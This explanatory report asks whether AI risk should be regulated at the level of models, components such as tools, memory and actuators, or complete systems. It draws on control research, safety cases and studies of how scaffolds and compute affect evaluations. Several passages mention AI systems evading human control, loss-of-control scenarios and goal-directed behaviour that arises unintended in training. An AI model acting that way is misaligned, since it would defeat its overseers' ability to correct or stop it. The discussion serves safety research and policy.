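# Regulating AI systems by components or as complete systems: tools, memory and actuators as sources of hazard

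## The parts of an AI system and the choice a regulator faces

An AI system consists of an AI model and the interface, software, tools, memory and equipment through which people use it. The model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. The other parts are usually separate products, often from different companies. A regulator can write rules for any of these parts, the complete system, what the system does, or the people who build it. The choice depends partly on whether the danger comes from the model or the complete system, which is still disputed.

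The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A component is any part of a system that someone can supply, change or remove separately, and the model counts as one.

A family might start by using a household assistant on a phone only to answer questions. Over time, they let it read their mail, then keep notes from earlier sessions, then pay the bills, and finally they connect it to the electric lock on the front door. The model stays the same throughout. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a product of roughly this kind called OpenClaw, an open-source assistant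 that takes requests through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. The guidance advises against using it as supplied in critical settings, including those with sensitive data or financial transactions.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training fixed the numbers inside the function (the weights), and answering a question does not change them. To build an answer, a short program picks one word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. So even in its first stage the assistant is a small system, made up of the model, the program that picks words, a screen to type on, and a page of standing instructions that set out the assistant's role. IMDA counts these instructions as a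 separate component.

If someone asks when the electricity bill is due, this version of the assistant can only explain where bills usually show the date. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out. The family opens the mailbox, finds the bill and pays it, so any mistake the assistant makes takes effect only if a person acts on it.

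To read the mail, the model needs a scaffold and a tool. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly, passes results back to it and organises multi-step work. A tool is a function outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a code runner or a payment service. The scaffold puts a description of the mailbox tool into the model's input. The model itself only produces text, so when someone asks about the bill, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search for "electricity" in messages since 1 November. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the input and calls the model again. The input now contains the bill, so the model can answer with the date. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how engineers build agents, describes a well-known version of this called ReAct, in which the model alternates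 between written reasoning and tool requests while outside software runs the loop.

Not all writers distinguish tools from scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that joins them to the model. Separate terms are useful to a regulator because a bank may supply the payment tool and a start-up the scaffold, and an order addressed to one would not apply to the other.

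The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* explains that a tool's supplier runs an MCP server, which presents what the tool offers in a standard format, and that compatible software sends requests to the server on an agent's behalf. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. The protocol's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

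Memory is information that sits outside the model's weights and that the scaffold gives back to it in later steps or sessions. Without it, every session starts from nothing. The scaffold can save a note that the plumber bills quarterly or that the landlord changed banks in March, then add it to the model's input when it seems relevant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the conversation currently in the model's input, a store that lasts for one session, a store that persists across sessions, and learned habits of tool use. The persistent store is the one that matters for the family. It lets the assistant compare this month's bill with last year's, but it also lets a note from March affect a payment in November.

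To pay bills, the assistant needs another tool, a connection to the bank, and the ability to plan. It has to break a goal such as "Deal with this month's bills" into steps: find the bills, discard duplicates, check each against earlier months, look at the balance, pay in order of due date, and file the receipts. The assistant is now an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with limited human direction.

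The lock adds an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor or a valve. The software changes very little. The model outputs a request to open the door in the same format as a request to search the mailbox, and the scaffold passes it to the lock. But this request moves a bolt, which can let someone walk in.

Some components are there to limit the others. IMDA's list of components includes access controls, guardrails that monitor and constrain an agent's behaviour, requirements for human approval, and logs. In the household assistant, these components include a spending limit at the bank and a button that someone must press before the door opens. A rule about components can require a part as well as forbid one.

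### Planning is not always a separate part

The functions of an AI system do not each belong to one fixed component, as planning shows. In some early designs, planning happened wholly outside the model. LLM+P, for example, used a separate planning program. Engineers then found prompts that led the model to write out its steps. According to Sang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 was the first model with planning built into its weights, through large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes.

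Sang and colleagues put the contrast in symbols. They write π_θ for the model's policy, the rule, fixed by the weights θ, that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. In a "pipeline" design the agent's action is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ),

which means that an outside workflow or prompt constrains and reshapes what the model proposes. In a "model-native" design

π_agent ≡ π_θ,

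and the agent's policy simply is the model's.

In the pipeline design of the household assistant, the app's maker writes a script (search, check, ask, pay) and the model fills in each step. In the model-native design, the app gives the model the goal and a list of tools, and the model decides the sequence. The maker could delete the script, but no one can remove planning from the model's weights, and an inspector who asked to see "the planning module" would find only the model. Chu meets the same difficulty in sorting security threats. The survey treats planning as a separate layer, but notes that this layer shares its weights with the underlying model and is an analytical category rather than a physically separate unit. Many products mix the two designs. According to IMDA, most agents in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

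Tool use and memory have also moved partly into the model. OpenAI's o3 learned when and how to call tools, and an experimental design called MemoryLLM keeps a set of memory tokens inside the model and updates them as it runs. But a model that has learned when to pay a bill still needs a bank connection to pay it. Payment services and locks remain outside the model, where someone can disconnect them.

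### Capability, propensity, affordance, hazard and risk

Capability is what a model or system can do when someone uses it well. A model that adds up twelve bills incorrectly when it must answer at once may get the total right if told to show its working, and should do better still with a calculator attached. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a model's full capability, for example with better software or more computing time. A test score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as holding "in specific conditions".

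Propensity is what a model or system tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose the mailbox contains a demand for €180 from a firm the family has never dealt with. One assistant pays it and another asks first. Both could have done either, so they differ in propensity rather than capability, and nobody can see the difference until a doubtful invoice arrives or a tester sends one.

A system's affordances are what its connections, permissions and surroundings allow it to do. IMDA uses a near equivalent, "action-space", for the range of actions open to an agent given its tools and its permissions to use them. Permission to read a mailbox and permission to send from it are different affordances, even if one tool provides both. Surroundings also matter, because control of the same lock lets the household assistant open a garden shed or the house, depending on which door the lock is on. A single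 tool can provide many affordances. IMDA points out that an agent with control of a computer and a browser can take any action that a person can take with them. With a browser and a saved bank password, the household assistant could pay bills without any payment tool.

A hazard is a condition or source that can lead to harm, such as the forged invoice in the mailbox or the assistant's standing permission to open the front door. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the assistant misreads one bill in 200 and each error costs the family €60 on average, the expected loss is 30 cents a bill. A confirmation step lowers the probability and a spending limit lowers the severity, but neither removes the forged invoice from the mailbox.

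The risk from the door is harder to calculate. The system might open it to the wrong person only very rarely, but a refund would not undo the harm. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that affect severity, along with access to sensitive data and the ability to change records as well as read them. It lists autonomy and task complexity among the factors that raise the probability.

### Four things a rule can attach to

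A regulator who wants to govern the household assistant has to decide whether the rule should apply to a part, a complete system, an activity or a developer. The sample rules below are invented, and each first applies to the assistant at a different point or for a different reason.

| The rule attaches to | Sample rule | Stage at which it first applies |
|---|---|---|
| A part | Every payment tool for AI models must ask a person to confirm sums over €100 | Paying bills |
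| A complete system | Every AI system on sale for controlling entry to a home must pass a test as assembled | Operating the lock |
| An activity | Anyone who moves money out of another person's account by automatic means must keep records and refund errors | Paying bills |
| A developer | Every company that spends over €100 million a year on training models must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Answering questions |

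The first of these is a component-level control, a requirement that applies to one part wherever people use it. The toolmaker builds in the confirmation once, and every assistant that uses the tool gets it. The rule doesn't cover the lock, or an assistant that pays through the bank's website in a browser. It does cover an identical payment tool in a shop's stock-ordering program, where a pause at every order over €100 may be only a nuisance. A rule on the model could apply from the first question the family typed, and it would apply in the same way after they had connected the front door.

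The rule on complete systems covers the combination the family uses. It calls for system-level evaluation, testing the assembled system with its actual tools, permissions and surroundings, so a tester could try the forged invoice, the old note and the lock together. But the rule applies only if somebody sold the complete system. If the family downloads the assistant from one firm, buys the lock from another and connects them over MCP, no seller ever offered the combined system that now controls the door. The sample rule also doesn't cover the earlier stages, although the assistant is already reading all the family's mail by then.

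A rule on an activity, such as moving money, applies however the system is built. It covers payments made through a tool or a browser, and it would also cover a plain scheduled transfer with no AI in it, which the drafter may or may not want. It does not cover anything short of moving money, including months of reading mail and storing notes. Unless the regulator also requires a licence in advance, the rule does not apply until the first payment goes out.

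The developer rule applies earliest, before the family has installed anything, because it binds the company that trained the model. It can cover matters that can't be seen by inspecting a part or product, such as how the company decides what to release. It doesn't cover the small firm that wrote the scaffold or the family, though a drafter can name other parties. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses a system under its authority.

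Several rules can also apply to one product. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. This overlap closes some gaps, but even with all four sample rules in force, the connection the family made between the assistant and the lock would still go untested.

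## Whether danger lies in the model or in the complete system

Suppose the household assistant pays the forged invoice and the family loses €180. Someone who says the danger "was in the model" could mean that the model was necessary, so the loss would not have happened without it. They could mean that it was sufficient, so the loss would have happened whatever else the family had connected. Or they could mean that the model is the best place to intervene, because changing it would prevent more harm at less cost than changing anything else.

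In the invoice case, the model was not sufficient to cause the loss, since it could not have paid anything without a bank connection. It was not strictly necessary either, because a crude script that pays every attachment named "invoice" would have lost the same €180. A list of approved payees at the bank would stop the payment whichever model or script sent it. In other cases, a part can be necessary for a harm and still be a poor place to intervene. Much of the dispute over models and systems comes from people supporting one of these claims and concluding another, for example by showing that a model is necessary for a harm and concluding that regulators should intervene there.

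### The argument from context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against looking for safety in the model, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their essay is mainly about misuse, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it, such as where a link leads.
2. The person using the model decides which of those facts go into its input.
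3. A model can accept or refuse a request only on the basis of its training and its input.
4. So a model that must block every harmful use of a general skill has to block the harmless uses too.
5. So the main defences against misuse must sit outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To prevent such emails entirely, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails. Scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses do better because they examine the attachment or the link.

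The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual abuse images of children are harmful regardless of what anyone does with them, so a model that produces them comes close to being sufficient for the harm. The first version of the essay also listed intimate images made without consent. A reader pointed out that the model's input doesn't show whether the person consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that the example fits their rule. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile, and think a developer can try to enforce it in the model. This exposes a gap between steps 4 and 5. Even where harm depends on context, the model can be the right place for a defence if refusing the harmless requests loses little of value. The argument needs the premise that such refusals would lose too much, which holds for emails but not for nude images.

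Step 2 also holds less well than it did in 2024, because an agent often has context that a chat model lacked then. The household assistant has access to the mailbox, last year's bills and a browser, so it could follow the link and find that the supposed electricity company set up its website last week. Such context helps most when an outsider is deceiving the user, and much less when the user means harm, because that user can disconnect the tools, lie about the purpose or spread the work over separate sessions.

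Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. It still follows that a model is not sufficient for an attack, but the suggestion that it adds little is weaker than it was. Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set research priorities for AI safety noted that multiple developers could no longer use their own tests to rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk.

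To deal with this kind of uncertainty, the essay recommends assessing marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing a model compared with existing models and non-AI tools. This makes the question of whether the model is necessary for a harm one of degree, and the answer varies by harm and over time. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for intimate images. Their judgement about software flaws looks out of date, since the Singapore group reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

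Some evidence suggests that context matters outside misuse as well. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice radiology questions under different conditions, including with no reference material and with clean evidence supplied. The condition accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence than the model family did. But whoever wrote the clean evidence knew the right answers, so results in that condition are an upper bound, and a hospital could not reproduce it. The ranking also depends on the range tested, because conditions that differ widely will account for more variation than models that are similar. The result is a good reason to test a clinical model with the material it will actually have, but it doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

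### When the model is the better place to intervene

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts many of these points but rejects the headline claim. O'Keefe argues that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to take safety measures at the model level. Other measures belong at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and choosing the right level takes skill.

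This claim is about where to intervene, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about context. They acknowledge that work on aligning models is not useless. The remaining dispute is about how often the model is the better place to intervene, which is partly a question of fact.

There are two reasons to think the model is often the right place for protection. First, a change to the model affects every product that uses the new version, while a filter in a household assistant protects only one household. Second, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and delete any filter that came with it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a closed model can monitor accounts, and that judging an account on hundreds of queries is easier than judging each query alone. Nobody can do this for a model running on someone else's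 computer. Email scanners and other defences at the target still work, but any other protection that survives has to be in the weights.

The University of Oxford (2025) described a test in which researchers filtered knowledge about biological threats out of a model's training text, then tried to teach it to the finished model. The filtered model resisted training on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and viral vectors, over 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). The university calls this over ten times more effective than the best earlier methods.

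That is decent evidence for O'Keefe's position, at least for one kind of knowledge. The drawback, which follows from step 4 of the context argument, is that a legitimate virologist gets a model with the same gaps as everyone else's. And if a model that never learned virology is given a search tool, it can still read some of the missing material. *Position* (2026), which argues for limiting capability as a goal separate from alignment, reaches a similar view. It sorts the available limits into three kinds: limits on training data, on the model's weights or internal representations, and on a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions. Each kind fails in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. One open problem it lists is compositional generalisation, where a model puts together an ability from pieces that looked harmless separately.

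### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Engineers faced a version of this question long before language models. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, as saying that safety is a property of whole systems rather than of their parts, and that engineers have to control it at that level.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is one of the main examples in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown and shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

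Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. Neither guarantees the other. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxic material. A payment tool that crashes every other day is unreliable, but it does no harm if each crash leaves the money where it was.

An accident requires the system to be in a hazardous state, and that state is a combination of what several parts, people and surroundings are doing at once. Because the requirements for each part describe only that part, every part can meet its requirements while the system is in a hazardous state, and checking the parts one by one will not reveal the hazard. Leveson (2026) adds in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software rarely "fails" as a valve does. It usually leads to losses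 by doing what its developers intended when that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it.

The lander crash supports only one of the two claims in Leveson's sentence about system properties. It shows that no single part was sufficient to cause the crash, but not that the remedy had to be system-wide. An instruction to ignore the legs above a certain height would have prevented that sequence of events by changing one component, although seeing the need for it required a view of the whole craft. Leveson's later paper allows for component-level remedies, since it extends the older approach and keeps controls on component failures. A drafter can therefore accept the argument completely and still write a component-level rule, provided the rule is based on an analysis of the complete system.

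### What carries over to a general-purpose model

Engineers can write down what a landing leg should do. *Engineering a Safer World* defines failure against such a description, so without stated or assumed requirements, nothing a part does counts as a failure. A general-purpose model has no such complete description. Its developers train it first and find out what it can do afterwards, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, and further abilities can appear when someone retrains it or adds a scaffold. Prompts, retrieved documents and tool interfaces also shape its behaviour so strongly that, according to the same paper, nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. Leveson's warning about checking parts separately therefore applies more strongly to models, because there is no full list of what to check.

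But generality also gives a reason to look at the model. A model that can find flaws in software takes that ability into every system that includes it, whereas a landing leg gives a different spacecraft no new skills. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a split between two fields over this. Traditional safety engineers assess downstream safety, which is the safety of a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier models assess upstream safety, which concerns what a model could do in any application, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Leveson's analysis needs a system, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights doesn't have one yet, or has thousands of possible ones.

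Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that safety depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance, which is a reason to examine each system where people use it. Reusing a model also spreads its faults. The participants contrasted one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same problem in their decision-making. This is a reason to examine the shared model, since testing one car reveals little about how many others have the same fault. Leveson notes that common faults can defeat redundancy. If the household adds a second assistant to check the first, the check is much less useful when both run the same model.

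"The system" can be defined at more than one level. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how a model with its scaffold and guardrails can become one component of a larger system, which may itself become a component of another. The paper classifies failures as model-level or system-level according to where each mainly arises, but it does not treat that level as the only cause. A regulator who requires testing "at system level" therefore has to define the system's boundary.

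### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in combination

On another view, the danger lies in a combination of properties, whichever parts of the system supply them. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, names three: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems high in all three. A narrow system stays within its field, a passive one needs a person to act on its output, and people can outperform a weak one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense but neither general nor autonomous, while a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.

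Aguirre turns this into graded rules. An AI system weak in all three properties would face no requirements. Developers of a system strong in two would have to register it before training, then undergo independent audits and provide a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Developers of a system strong in all three would need approval before training. They would also be liable for harm without proof of fault, unless they could show that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. As a backstop, Aguirre would prohibit any model that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ a second in use.

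The research priorities from the Singapore meeting use the same three dimensions, credited to Aguirre's diagram, and attach a line of work to each: confining agents to limit autonomy, removing hazardous knowledge to limit generality, and matching a system's intelligence to what its task needs. Confinement applies to the system, while removing knowledge applies to the model, so the combination view does not by itself favour regulating one over the other. If a harm requires all three properties, removing any one prevents it, and the regulator can choose whichever is easiest to remove and hardest to restore.

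Of the three properties, autonomy may be the easiest to restore once removed. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out many-step tasks, even if nobody has done so yet, and warns that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. Scaffolds are now common, and some models have planning in their weights. A rule that applied only once a finished product was autonomous could therefore come too late. On this reading, the three-part test is closer to a test of the model, because a model with enough generality and intelligence already nearly meets it. Access is different because a model can't reach the family's bank or front door until someone connects them.

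Danger probably does not require all three properties, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a longer list that includes capability, autonomy, access and persistence, and say that it is neither a universal checklist nor sufficient for catastrophe. People can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

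The view that danger comes from the combination of a model and its deployment is stronger for loss of control, in which an AI system acts and no one can stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require both a range of advanced capabilities and people deploying the system where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm, so a capable model is necessary but not sufficient. Experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough, and at what level, so drafters cannot yet define a precise threshold for the combination.

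### Keeping a predictor apart from the software that acts

If autonomy is what makes a capable general model dangerous, a developer might try to build a model without autonomy and leave all actions to separate software. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They think models acquire it by imitating human text and through training that rewards outputs for their effects on people.

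The model in their design only estimates probabilities. A preparatory step rewrites the training text so that "someone claimed x" is distinct from "x is true". The predictor Q then learns to approximate

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x),

where Pₙ is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give statement y in context x, after updating an initial set of beliefs on n items of data. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens once someone uses it.

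A scaffold that people can audit supplies any action. Before it releases an answer or takes a step, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if it goes ahead (p₁) and if it holds back (p₀). It stops when

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold. Suppose the predictor puts the family's chance of losing money to fraud at 5% if the assistant pays the doubtful invoice and 0.1% if it waits. The left side comes to about 4 (in natural logarithms), so with α set at 2 the payment does not go out.

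Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in the training steers towards such patterns. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if their assumptions hold, including that such predictors are rare among all those training could produce. Their argument does not cover errors caused simply by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. The preparatory step has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm.

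The assembled system may still be an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of one. If the family gives the scaffold a bank connection and the goal "Deal with this month's bills", the result is an agent, even if the predictor alone is not. The design does put the pursuit of goals into code that an auditor can read, which is better than having goals hidden in weights. The benefit is smaller if the scaffold uses the predictor to work out what a skilled bookkeeper would do next and then does it, because much of the planning would then come from the predictor and safety would depend heavily on the check against α.

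The proposal therefore supports intervening in the model to address one hazard, unintended goals that arise in training. It is not a reason to skip inspecting the finished assistant. The same predictor would work with a scaffold that has no check, and even in the intended design, someone could raise α, which is a setting in the deployment software.

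## Measuring what computing time, software, memory and other agents add

To measure what a part adds, an evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the part and compares the results. Suppose the household assistant handles 90 of 100 test bills correctly with the notes it keeps between sessions, and 70 of the same 100 without them. The notes added 20 percentage points to its accuracy, for that model on those bills. The instructions, the other tools and the time allowed also have to stay the same, and each bill needs several attempts because a model's answers vary from run to run.

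Those 20 points may not carry over to another model. To find out, the evaluator needs a factorial design, which tests every model with every version of the part. Write Y for the success rate. The interaction between the notes and models A and B is

I = [Y(B, notes) − Y(B, no notes)] − [Y(A, notes) − Y(A, no notes)].

If I is zero, the notes add the same amount to both models. If it isn't, no single number describes what they add.

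Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, give a striking example. They tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning the code behind published research. Three of their models ran in both of these scaffolds:

| Model | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.1% | 100% | +17.9 points |
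| GPT-5.4 | 84.6% | 51.3% | −33.3 points |

The effect of changing the scaffold differs by about 51 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An evaluator who tested only Opus 4.6 would recommend CORE-Agent, while one who tested only GPT-5.4 would advise against it. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had higher reasoning settings in OpenCode, but the same difference in setting raised GPT-5.4's score by only 2.5 points in another scaffold, Codex CLI.

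Interactions like this limit what a league table of models can show. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete model-scaffold systems the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models it was 0.15 to 0.84. Adding tasks helps only up to a ceiling of

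σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n),

where σ²_M is the variation due to the models, σ²_MA is the variation due to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds. If pairings cause half as much variation as models do, the ceiling is 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.89 with four, however many tasks the evaluator adds. A regulator could therefore trust a benchmark's ranking of products and still have little reason to trust a ranking of models drawn from the same data.

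### Computing time

Evaluators can most easily change how long the system may work. They measure this in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published two sets of results on this in 2026.

In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported work with the security company Irregular. AISI gave models from November 2025 and earlier up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a private set of cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained much less. The average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so almost anyone with access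 to the model can afford the extra capability.

The later study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered more subjects. It ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, through one simple scaffold. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published tests usually allow.

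| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
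| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The HealthBench result is closer to a true null, since a budget some 600 times larger added almost nothing, but it applies only to one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten separate attempts and counted a success if any succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%.

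AISI also estimates a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes four times out of five. For the most capable models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the gap between older and newer models widened as the budget grew. The gain therefore depends on both the model and the budget. A regulator who measured it on last year's model and added it to this year's score would underestimate the newer model's capability.

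Newer models gain more than older ones when the system spends extra tokens on one long attempt, but generally gain less when it spreads them over many short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

The large-budget result also depended on the scaffold, which summarized earlier work when the input grew too long and let the model submit again after a wrong answer. In one of the two conditions, it also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Someone writing software can often get such feedback by running the code, but a family asking which of two invoices is genuine usually can't. AISI said in March that it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

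A low token cap is still useful for comparing models from different years. AISI tracks progress with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, because without the cap recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this method understates what the models can do. The results are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

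### Scaffolds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed published gains from tools, prompts, scaffolds and other additions to finished models. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement, which was more than fivefold for most additions. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models they covered are long out of date. Researchers have since measured scaffolds directly.

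Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold was the ReAct loop described earlier. The others were a planner-actor-rater design, which splits the work among three roles, and a planner-then-executor design, which writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs interrupted by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points across the three scaffolds, and a statistical test gave strong evidence that scaffolds do not affect all the models equally.

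Starace points out that the ReAct version had a different web tool and no text editor, so the 28-point difference combines the effects of the scaffold and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and the effect of switching between them depended on the model. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 85% with planner-then-executor. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with planner-actor-rater.

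Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model, Opus, had the largest gap. Regulators can't assume that models will depend less on their scaffolds as they improve.

The choice between two good scaffolds may matter much less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding products with the research nonprofit's own general scaffolds. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage over ReAct, beating it in 50.7% of resamplings of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. These results are narrow, partly because METR had probably paired each model with the stronger of its two general scaffolds. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.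 Every system in the comparison also had a working scaffold, so the results don't show how these models would do without one.

### Tools and memory

Some tools supply information the model lacks, and others only process what is already in its input. Experiments on the second kind have found surprisingly little benefit. Thyme and DeepEyesV2 are two small open models that write code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with their tools, tested them again with instructions not to use any, and tested another model trained without examples of tool use. Average accuracy barely depended on the tools. Of the problems solved with tools, 93% for DeepEyesV2 and 96% for Thyme were also solved in at least one setting without them. In one case, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote code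 that only displayed the photograph again.

The overlap is somewhat overstated because the tool-free side gets two chances at each problem. It also comes from two small models that had already been given the image, whereas the household assistant has no bill to read without the mailbox tool.

Information from a tool helps only if the model uses it. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether six models revise their answers when the details of a patient's case change. With a tool for reading sections of the patient's chart, five of the models improved by 2.5 to 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 did not improve, although it retrieved the same sections as the others.

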